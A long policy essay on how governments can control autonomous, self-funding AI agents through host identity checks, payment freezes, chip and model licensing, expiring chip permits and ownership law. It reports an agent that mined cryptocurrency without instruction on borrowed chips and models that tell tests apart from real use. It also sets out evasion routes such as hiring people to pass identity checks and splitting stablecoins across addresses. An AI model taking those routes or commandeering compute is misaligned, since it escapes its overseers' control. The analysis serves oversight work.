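An agent that rents a server needs an account with a hosting company, and unless its clients pay in cryptocurrency, it also needs a bank or card account. The companies that provide these accounts can check a customer's identity before opening one, and can close it later. For decades, banks have had a duty to make these "know your customer" checks. Cloud companies in the United States mostly have no such duty, and a federal attempt to impose one stalled.

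### How a host admits and removes a customer

Hosts differ, but a typical sequence runs like this:

1. The customer supplies an email address and a means of payment. Cloud companies and others told the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that hosts normally require these two things and otherwise collect no uniform set of data, according to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).
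2. The host checks that the payment works. If the customer uses a bank card, a bank has usually identified the cardholder already, so the host gets some benefit from the bank's check. Digital money offers no such help.
3. Some hosts also ask for an identity document or company papers, particularly from customers who want a lot of expensive hardware.
4. While the account is open, the host meters the customer's use, logs the network addresses from which people sign in, and receives complaints from anyone the customer's machines attack.
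5. If something looks wrong, the host can limit the account, demand an explanation, stop the machines or close the account.

The signals in the fourth step reveal more about how much computing a customer uses than about what it is for. The benefits agent and the invoice agent from the tax example would look much the same to a host, since each is a model running steadily on rented chips. The host probably wouldn't learn about the fake invoices until a victim complained.

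Closing an account also achieves little if the customer can quickly open another. BIS says foreign hackers do this, moving to replacement servers before anyone can trace them. An identity check lets a host recognise a customer it has already banned, if the customer cannot easily get a second identity.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The American proposal was originally a response to those hackers, not to AI agents. In January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of cloud companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed in October 2023, added that cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models and make their foreign resellers check identities too.

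BIS published its proposal on 29 January 2024. It covered free trials, shared servers and whole rented machines. A host would have to do the following:

- Collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses.
- Work out whether the customer and its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was any individual who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it.
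- Verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners before opening an account, using documents or other methods.
- Set out in writing when it would refuse, restrict or close an account because it could not form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.
- Keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties, as the law firm Akin (2024) pointed out.

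An agent could not have been a customer under these rules, because a customer had to be a natural person or an entity. It would have needed to use a person's or a company's account. If five people each owned 20% of the company, none would reach the 25% ownership threshold, so the host would have to find out who had "substantial control", a phrase on which BIS was still asking for advice. If a program made all the company's decisions, the host might have no individual to name.

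The rules' focus on foreigners left a bigger gap. Once a host had confirmed that only Americans owned an account, the rest of the rules no longer applied to that account. An American could therefore have launched a self-funding agent from an ordinary account. The reporting duty covered only training, so renting eight chips to run a trained model would not have triggered a report.

BIS stopped taking comments on the proposed rule on 29 April 2024 and appears never to have finished it. Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the training reports and weakened the basis for the reseller checks. A White House notice from March 2026 marks the Biden order as revoked but not the 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could probably still impose the basic check, though it seems in no hurry to do so. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews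 Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists a separate rule on cloud computing in the supply chain among the highlights of the department's plans, but not this one. Two policy trackers, Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, list the proposed rule as neither adopted nor withdrawn.

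As of December 2026, American cloud companies appear to have no general duty to identify their customers. However, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that an export rule from November makes suppliers ask about some data-centre customers. The rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from China and certain other countries.

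### Why regulate through hosts, and why not

Large hosts are much easier for a government to find than individual agents. It cannot watch every program, and a court cannot summon an agent that has no known owner. Hosts, however, bill every customer and can stop a machine within seconds, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. When BIS announced its proposal, it noted that other industries already identify customers to prevent fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. Customer identity records would also let investigators find out who had rented a particular machine.

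A legal duty to check customers' identities works better than voluntary checks, because it stops a host from profiting by serving customers that others turn away. But it does this only within one country.

The privacy objections are serious. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, points out that hosts would have to demand proof of status from Americans to identify foreign customers. CDT also objects to storing personal data for long periods, and to reports that would give the government details about customers without the subpoena or other legal process that American law requires. The objection to the reports matters less now that Trump has revoked the order behind them. The objection about proof of status applies to any scheme that singles out one group of customers, and checking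 everyone instead would mean collecting even more data.

Industry groups concentrated on cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks expensive, especially for small businesses, and ineffective against abuse at scale. It wanted the government to promote good methods of detecting abuse instead. i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, objected in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to the proposal's breadth and its assumptions about what hosts can see. Both groups represent companies that would pay for the checks, so they are likely to stress the expense.

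Identity checks would cost small hosts more per customer than large ones. If a checking system costs $300,000 a year to run, a host with a million customers pays 30 cents per customer, while a host with 3,000 pays $100. Some small hosts would close or sell to larger ones. Agents would then have fewer hosts to rent from, which would help with control, but the remaining hosts would have more power over everyone else who rents a server. They could raise prices or shut out a competitor. BIS tried to limit the burden by letting hosts fit their checks to their size and risks, letting resellers adopt a larger company's procedures, and offering exemptions to hosts with good defences against abuse.

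Another common complaint was that the checks would not work. SIIA, which represents software companies, expected evasion, and some respondents to an earlier BIS consultation thought skilled attackers would get round any identity check. That may well be true of foreign hackers, but an AI agent is in a weaker position because it has no face or passport of its own and no friends to help it.

### Whether checks stop agents

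Identity checks seem to hold agents back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) identifies them as a step that models could not reliably complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured this since 2025. In its early results, agents could do much of the work of renting a server but struggled to prove their identity.

Such findings go out of date quickly. The international report published in February 2026 described agents that could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and newer models are considerably better. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss something a model would do elsewhere.

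Even a more capable model has no passport or legal standing, so it must deceive the host or find a person to help. Gemini 4 Neon made up dates of birth in Andon Labs' business test, but this shows little about strong checks. A form that asks only for a date of birth is a very weak check, and the organisers had already arranged the bank accounts.

An agent can hold digital money much more easily than a bank account, because no one has to approve a Bitcoin wallet. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, note that researchers who test models for self-replication check whether a model can set up such a wallet, because getting money is a step towards getting compute. An agent may therefore be able to pay for a server well before it can pass a careful host's identity check.

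### Where nobody checks

An agent that fails a check at one company can look for a seller of compute that doesn't check identity. On some online markets, people rent out their idle chips for digital money, and software matches them with customers. The chip owner may never learn who the customer is.

These markets do not yet look like a good substitute for a cloud company. Allen and colleagues conclude that the industry has mostly tried to show that scattered machines can train large models at all, and still needs to show where they can compete on cost. But an agent turned away by careful hosts might pay extra to use these markets anyway.

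The 2024 proposal defined a provider as any US person who offers such a service, so it would have applied to many of the sellers. Read literally, it would have required a student who rented out a gaming computer to keep a written customer identification programme. No agency could enforce that against thousands of people renting out computers at home. It would do better to regulate whoever runs the market. Often someone does, because many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", as Allen and colleagues put it.

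A reseller rents machines from a cloud company and rents them out to its own customers, whom the cloud company may not know. BIS complained that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities, which makes it harder for investigators to identify who used a machine. The cloud company can close the reseller's account, but that also cuts off all the reseller's other customers, just as cutting power to a building to stop one server shuts down everything else in it.

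Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own server does not need a cloud host, so only the company that sold the server had a chance to question the buyer. If the server has changed owners since, that company's records may identify the wrong person.

An agent could also pay someone to sign up with real documents, pass the identity check, and let the agent use the account. Marino and Juels worry that cryptocurrency will help agents attract human collaborators, partly because a program on a blockchain can guarantee payment for completed work even when neither side trusts the other. The identity check would still be somewhat useful, because investigators would have the name of a person to question. That prospect should make many people refuse, or at least ask for more money.

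Some agents take computing capacity without paying for it. Marino and Juels mention an agent under development at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without human instruction, reportedly on chips meant for training. Identity checks do not prevent this, because the chips belong to a legitimate owner or the account belongs to a customer who has already passed the checks. The owner has to notice the unexplained use, and a company that runs thousands of its own chips gets no outside bill to alert it.

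### What payment companies can stop

Banks and card companies have stronger powers than most hosting companies. They can refuse to open an account, freeze a balance, block a payment and often reverse one. Ordinary money nearly always passes through such a company, as Marino and Juels explain, and governments use this to fight money laundering.

Most cryptocurrency has no company in that position. Nobody can halt a payment without controlling most of the computers that run the network, and nobody can reverse it afterwards. This protects an agent's money from the authorities, but it also means the agent can't undo its own mistakes. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000 instead.

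Exchanges convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money, and some wallet companies hold their customers' keys, so regulators often require these businesses to identify their customers. These checks give companies back some control, but an agent can avoid both kinds of business if it earns cryptocurrency and finds a host that accepts it.

Stablecoins are easier to control because a company issues them. A program on the blockchain records how many coins each address holds, and the issuer can build a deny-list into that program. When the issuer adds an address to the list, the program rejects any attempt to move that address's coins, even by someone with the correct key. Some issuers can also confiscate the coins. An agent that ignored a court order could therefore keep spending its ether but not its frozen stablecoins. Circle issues the coin used in nearly all x402 payments, so it could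 stop most agents from buying anything through x402.

An issuer can freeze an agent's stablecoins only if it knows which addresses belong to the agent. Suppose an agent spends $25 a day on compute and has $1,000 in stablecoins, enough for 40 days. It would lose everything in a freeze if it kept the money at one address, but only $100, or four days of compute, if it spread the money evenly over ten addresses and the issuer identified one. The agent can also exchange its stablecoins for ether, which the issuer cannot freeze, before the issuer acts. Marino and Juels observe that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them, which suggests that issuers often act too late or never find the right address.

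On 18 June 2026 five US federal agencies also proposed rules requiring stablecoin issuers to identify their customers under the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, according to Mayer Brown's *Know Your Stablecoin Customer* (2026). The comment period closed on 21 August, and the agencies plan to give issuers 12 months to prepare once the rules are final. *FinCEN's Stablecoin CIP Boundary Leaves a Critical Role*, by the consultancy GlassRatner, suggests that the duty would cover only customers who deal directly with the issuer (the primary market). An agent that received coins from its clients and spent them on compute would not be such a customer, but the issuer could still freeze its balance.

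Banks have lost a possible source of information about who is behind a company and now have to rely on their own enquiries. In August 2026 the US Treasury's financial-crime unit permanently ended the duty of American companies to report their beneficial owners and confirmed that it would delete the reports it already had (Puplett, 2026, *The US KYC landscape just shifted. Here’s what banks need to understand*).

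### Fewer agents, or none

Qu and colleagues argue that central control of this kind affects how common self-sovereign agents are, not whether they exist. Their condition for replication illustrates how this could work. Suppose, as before, that an agent needs $40 to set up a copy of itself, and that identity checks add $200 because it must pay a person to open the accounts. How much the checks slow the agent depends on how much money it can save.

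| Agent's daily savings | Time to afford a copy without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| $4 (small freelance jobs) | 10 days | 60 days |
| $40 (a better business) | 1 day | 6 days |
| $375 (fake invoices) | 2.6 hours | 15 hours |

Suppose hosts take 30 days on average to remove a copy. Without identity checks, the number of $4 agents would double about every 10 days. With checks, hosts would remove copies twice as fast as new ones appeared, and a population of 1,000 would shrink to about two in a year. The population might never stay at zero, because if somebody launched one new agent a month, about two would be running at any given time. The checks would do much less to limit the invoice agent, because hosts would have to remove its copies within 15 hours on average to make their number fall.

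The claim is convincing for agents that use small downloadable models, since these agents can run on private machines and take payment in ether. It is less convincing for agents that need the strongest models, which have few possible hosts. If all of those hosts identified their customers and protected their own systems, an agent without a human sponsor might have nowhere to run.

Whether making such agents rare is enough depends on how much harm a single agent can do. If identity checks eliminated 998 out of 1,000 agents, the remaining two would be a nuisance if they sent spam, but still a serious danger if they could break into banks.

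## Licences for chips, data centres and models

A host that checks a customer's identity usually still decides for itself whether to serve that customer. Licensing gives part of that decision to a government, because a supplier that needs a licence must refuse the customer until the government grants one. A government can require licences for selling chips, renting out their capacity, or releasing a model. The United States used some form of all three in 2026. It was worried about China and hacking rather than agents without owners, so its rules apply to companies and foreign nationals and affect an agent only through its suppliers.

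The most familiar licences are those for selling chips. Conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allow some sales of advanced chips to China, but a product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely.

### Renting out chips

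Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS, the agency that proposed the identity checks in 2024, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. As demand for AI chips fell in China, it rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to National Law Review (2026).

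On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule to close this route. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

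Several details make the rule harder to avoid:

- BIS adds up the capacity of sites that work as a single system, so an owner gains nothing by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
- A chip seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
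- The rule also covers customers from other countries that train models for a company in a listed country, or provide models to one.
- A data centre that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later starts serving such companies above the limit, even if somebody else imported the chips.

Jones Day points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule simply by not asking.

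Data centres that were already providing this much capacity have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS will consider each application separately. It exempts computing used only by commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to confirm this exemption before relying on it, because the rule's introduction appears to contradict it.

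Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered chips exported for a data centre where a company from a listed country uses more than half the capacity. If a court rejected BIS's reading of its powers, the government could still control chip sales but would have much less control over how foreign owners used the chips.

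### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these steps per second with 8-bit numbers.

One H100: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Chips needed to pass the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

One eight-chip server: 8 × 15,832 = 126,656 TPP, or about 1% of the limit

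With newer chips the numbers are smaller. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed the limit.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so 94 of the eight-chip H200 servers described earlier would stay just below the new limit. A Chinese company could therefore run 94 copies of the largest downloadable models in one foreign data centre without exceeding it.

Those 94 servers would draw about 940 kW, far less than the 50 MW and 75 MW thresholds in the American electricity rules. The chip rule therefore applies to much smaller sites, but an agent that runs on one server is still far below the rule's limit. At the rental price used earlier, 758 H100s cost about $54,600 a day, and no agent in the business tests earned close to that much.

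Even an agent that could afford this many chips would usually fall outside the rule. An American or French company could rent the chips for the agent, because the rule depends on where the customer is based. Data centres inside the United States are also exempt, since chips installed there have not left the country. A customer from a listed country could apparently rent 500 H100s from each of three unconnected hosts and stay below the limit with each. The rule also puts no conditions on what an agent may do with the chips.

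To cover agents, BIS would have to drop the nationality test and lower the limit to about one server. That would be a much bigger job, because the chips that the leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents, would make fewer than 6,000 groups of 758 but more than 560,000 eight-chip servers. The record-keeping would still help to control agents, because chip sellers now have a reason to ask data centres who their customers are.

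### Whether a lack of chips slows a developer

A shortage of chips probably delays new models, though the evidence from 2026 is mostly forecasts. The Chinese developer Moonshot rents its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who expects the six-month gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until about mid-2027.

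Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already late with its GLM-5.5 model, but the new rule cannot be the only cause. The model was due in the month the rule took effect, and American companies had also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

Suppliers and customers also appear to have changed their behaviour. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can use. Idle chips suggest that hosts are taking the rule seriously, but they don't show how much longer it now takes a Chinese developer to train a model.

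Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that the limits would mainly affect pretraining, the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks a move to Chinese chips could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to outside controls. Emerson's theory of power also predicts such a move, since the weaker party has a reason to find another supplier. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether systems built from Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

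### Permits that expire inside the chip

These licences work only if people obey them or officials catch those who don't. Engineers could instead build chips that stop working without a valid permit. Two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, published studies of such controls in January 2024. A typical design works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a key for checking the licensor's signature. The key cannot create new signatures.
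2. When the chip needs a permit, it produces a random number. The owner sends this number and the chip's identity to the licensor, by memory stick if necessary.
3. If the licensor approves, it signs a permit for that chip and that random number, valid for a set time or amount of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs until it reaches the limit. It then stops, or slows down drastically, until it receives another permit.

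The random number stops the owner from reusing an old permit, and the chip's identity stops owners from sharing permits. Because the permit limits the amount of computation rather than time, the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. This limit resembles gas on Ethereum, except that the chip counts the computation and the permit can be free.

RAND also studied a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a limited group of other chips. This would make it hard to combine many small purchases into a training cluster. It would do little to constrain an agent that needs only eight chips, because somebody could sell the agent a fixed set of eight.

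A permit could also last until the licensor revokes it. The difference matters most when officials have lost track of a chip.

| Event | Permit that lasts until revoked | Permit that lapses after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler takes the chip to an unknown place | It keeps running | It stops within 30 days if nobody there can renew the permit |
| The owner blocks the licensor's messages | It keeps running | It stops within 30 days |
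| The owner dies or loses interest | It keeps running | It stops within 30 days, unless software renews the permit |
| The licensor's system fails for six weeks | It keeps running | It stops, although its owner has done nothing wrong |

A permit that lapses by default is therefore much better for stopping an abandoned agent on its own server. But renewal would need a step the agent could not complete alone, such as a strong identity check, or the agent could apply for the next permit itself. Neither design would do much to stop an agent on a rented server. The host would renew the permits for all its chips, usually without knowing what each customer was running.

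Automatic expiry also makes mistakes disruptive. If the licensor wrongly refused 0.1% of renewals in a cluster of 100,000 chips, 100 chips would stop, enough to interrupt a large training run. The licensor could reduce the risk by letting owners renew after 20 days, which would leave ten days to correct an error before the licence expired.

Permits can depend on where the chip is. To check this, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there by fibre. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem closer, someone would have to extract the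 chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required location checks on export-controlled chips. These checks would help officials keep track of hardware, which Barnett considers hard to find again once governments have lost track of it. A chip's location does not reveal what the chip is running, so the checks would not help officials find an agent.

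### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can stop many more agents at once by restricting the model they use. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day.

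An agent that relied only on Fable 5 therefore lost its model, wherever its own program was running. A power cut to one data centre would have affected far fewer agents. But no other Anthropic model was affected, and an agent with an account at another developer could switch to that developer's models.

The Commerce Department's letter did not describe the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could do the same, and that a rule against such narrow weaknesses would stop almost every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government had shared its evidence only verbally.

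National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes the order as an unpublished letter that required export licences before foreign users could have access. The Federal Register carried no notice of it. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions after Fable 5 returned. At a summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would harm foreign economies and American AI companies.

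### Whether the US now licenses models

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. That executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created one anyway. He says that no single step amounts to licensing, but developers who have seen what happened to Anthropic cannot safely refuse a request.

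OpenAI's next release supports this argument. The company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the unpublished framework covered. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the programme in June as involuntary preapproval.

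Conner's argument is convincing about the practical effect, since a company that expects to lose its best model for weeks will usually wait for permission. It is a less convincing account of the law, because OpenAI agreed to a request and no published rule required it to wait. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants would also know what standard they had to meet and how long a decision would take. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could publish the abilities that trigger a review while keeping its test methods secret, much as it publishes hardware limits in export rules.

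The remote-access rule shows how this would work in practice. A chip seller can work out whether 700 H100s exceed 12 million TPP, but the developer of a new model has no published figure to check. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule abolished a licence requirement for exporting model weights that BIS had introduced in January 2025 and then decided not to enforce.

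### Published weights and old chips

The June order worked because Anthropic ran both models on servers it could control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights. An agent that has downloaded the weights can keep using them after the developer's government orders a withdrawal.

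Many users already have this option. In mid-2026, Chinese models, many of them downloadable, handled roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In July, US government evaluators judged the downloadable model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model from about six months earlier. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months. If this pattern continues, keeping a dangerous private model off the market would delay agents with similar abilities by perhaps six to nine months. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws such agents might exploit, but the licence would not stop the downloadable model once it arrived.

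Chip licences could lengthen the delay. If Moonshot needs 12 months instead of six to train its next flagship, agents will wait longer for a stronger downloadable model. The remote-access rule may therefore affect agents more by slowing the supply of new models than by restricting the chips agents run on. It will not delay models whose weights people already have.

A government could require a licence to publish model weights, but in the United States this requirement might face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections.

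Chips already in use create a similar problem. Jimmy Goodrich of RAND says in Swanson and Tobin's *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that "you can't control what's already there." By 2021, before the American controls began, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had acquired at least 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It said it trained a later model on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within the first limits. Swanson and Tobin report that BIS took about a year to ban the H800 and that Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime.

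That is less true since November, because a data centre may now need a licence to change how it uses chips it already has. But BIS still has to find out about the change and have some power over the owner. Expiring permits would similarly fail to cover older chips unless manufacturers could add them after sale. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed adding them through a firmware update and said the H100 probably had the necessary security features. An owner who had hidden a chip would have no reason to install the update, and the chip could keep working for years.

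### Who controls the licensor

A licensor with the power to stop dangerous agents can also use it to favour its friends. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June executive order relies on broad presidential discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. According to Conner, that discretion would allow a president to secretly give one political party early access to the best models before an election, or to hold back a company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own.

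Conner accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose how it used the power, courts could review its decisions, and Congress might be able to overturn them. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but courts and legislatures may take months to act, and a model can lose much of its commercial value in that time.

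Expiring chip permits would concentrate power even more. Whoever held the signing key could shut down every chip that needed a permit by refusing renewals, and a thief who copied the key could approve any chip. The designers could divide the key among five institutions and require any three of them to sign each permit. A thief would then need to compromise three institutions, and three would have to refuse before the chips stopped. But dividing the key would do little to limit a government's power if all five institutions belonged to that government.

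## Whether every agent can be given an owner

A government that licenses chips or models can influence an agent only through its suppliers. An owner provides a more direct way to control the agent, because the tax office can tax the owner, a victim can sue them, and a court can order them to switch the agent off. None of these measures works if the owner has died or is hiding, or if the agent never had one.

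Frank Fagan, a law professor, argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that long-established property rules could give almost every agent an owner. If people can trace an agent to its maker, Fagan would apply accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. If they cannot, the agent would usually go to the first person to take control of it.

### Agents with a known maker

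Under accession, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest belongs to the owner of the money that earned it. Whether a connection is close enough to establish ownership depends on social norms, which are still unsettled for AI.

Fagan tests the rule on an imaginary company, Parent, Inc., which builds a program called Orphan AI to find gaps between existing patents and suggest inventions to fill them. Parent instructs the program to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., and uses some of the inventions to sell medical software. Existing law would probably not allow this, so Fagan assumes the law has changed.

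Most of the traditional cases fit agents poorly. Crops stay in the soil and a film adaptation resembles the book, but an agent can run far from its maker and resemble nothing the maker owns. Fagan finds a closer match in mixed goods, which belong to whoever supplied the more valuable ingredient. Under that rule, Parent would own the new company because it made Orphan AI, which found the inventions.

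One could argue the opposite from David Hume, who listed separateness among the reasons for treating one part of a compound thing as more important, which would favour Orphan AI. Fagan settles the matter by incentives, since a developer that expected to lose its agents' output would invest less in them. A developer would spend 91 on a project worth 100, but not if a 10% chance of losing it cut its expected value to 90.

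This argument is persuasive for spin-offs that make money. If the medical software had injured patients, Parent would have a strong reason to insist that Orphan, Inc. was separate. Fagan suggests that courts could still hold Parent responsible through strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Without a rule like this, developers would disown any agent that caused harm while still claiming the profitable ones.

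### Agents that nobody can trace

Fagan's simplest example of a business that could outlast its owner is an automated newsletter, which collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payments. Suppose it earns $20 a day after costs, or $7,300 a year, and has $3,000 in its wallet. If records show who made the newsletter, the maker owns it by accession. If there are no records, its ownership depends on where it runs.

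If the newsletter agent runs on a server that only one company uses, accession gives it to that company. Outsiders cannot easily reach the server, so the agent probably came from somebody inside, perhaps an employee who has since left. The company can also switch the server off. Fagan would apply the same rule to malicious agents and suggests that insurance could cover the costs. That seems harsh if the agent broke in. The victims of the malicious agent that Symantec caught would own the program that attacked them, and might be held responsible for its attacks on others.

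If the newsletter agent has moved to a shared cloud, Fagan prefers first possession, the rule under which a hunter who captures a wild elk owns it. The cloud company would not automatically become the owner, because it did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. If a specialist could gain access for $5,000, the capture would be profitable:

Value in the first year: $3,000 + $7,300 = $10,300

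Left after the cost of capture: $10,300 − $5,000 = $5,300

The specialist could then sell the agent to a publisher that would run it better. Competition would waste some of the gain. If two specialists each spent $5,000, they would use up $10,000 to capture something worth $10,300.

Some agents would cost more to capture than they are worth to the captor. The invoice agent from the tax example takes $400 a day from small businesses. A captor could not lawfully continue the fraud and would probably have to return the money, so nobody has a private reason to spend $5,000 capturing the agent. But if it would otherwise run for another 100 days, stopping it would save its victims $40,000. Fagan proposes that governments or charities offer bounties in such cases. A $10,000 bounty would repay the captor and still cost far less than the fraud. Declaring the government the owner would achieve nothing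 until somebody had secured the agent, and could discourage others from trying to capture it.

Software is harder to capture than an elk. Specialists cannot normally break good modern encryption by computation alone. They need to find a mistake or a leaked key, and there may be neither if the agent runs in sealed hardware. Breaking into a cloud account is also a crime in the United States. Fagan suggests that legislators could permit it for untraceable agents, but an intruder could then break into someone's private account and claim to have mistaken it for an ownerless one.

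Copying causes a further problem, because capturing one copy of an agent leaves the others running, whereas a hunter who takes an elk removes it from the forest. A bounty for each copy would even reward people for secretly releasing more.

Ownership also matters less for stopping a harmful agent in a cloud, because the cloud company can shut down the machine once somebody identifies it. First possession works best for harmless, useful agents that someone could easily take over, and these are the ones that least need controlling.

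### Disowning an agent to avoid tax

Some owners may want to disown their agents to avoid tax, a worry the economist Tyler Cowen raised in Advisor Perspectives' *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023). An owner could program an agent to serve them, renounce ownership, and keep using its services tax-free. Untaxed agents would have an advantage over people who pay tax on their work. Better alignment, meaning success in getting agents to do what people want, would make the problem worse, because an owner gives up very little by disowning an agent that will remain obedient.

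Cowen proposes taxing agents directly and having them file returns. The rate could arguably be higher than for people, because agents do not enjoy leisure, but it would have to leave them able to invest in improving themselves.

Fagan would rather find an owner for an agent than let the agent legally own property and pay tax itself. An agent with that legal status could cheat as a person might, by creating untraceable agents to earn money for it. If officials can trace a disowned agent, the doctrine of accession assigns it to its maker, who owes the tax. Otherwise, anyone may capture it, so the former owner risks losing it.

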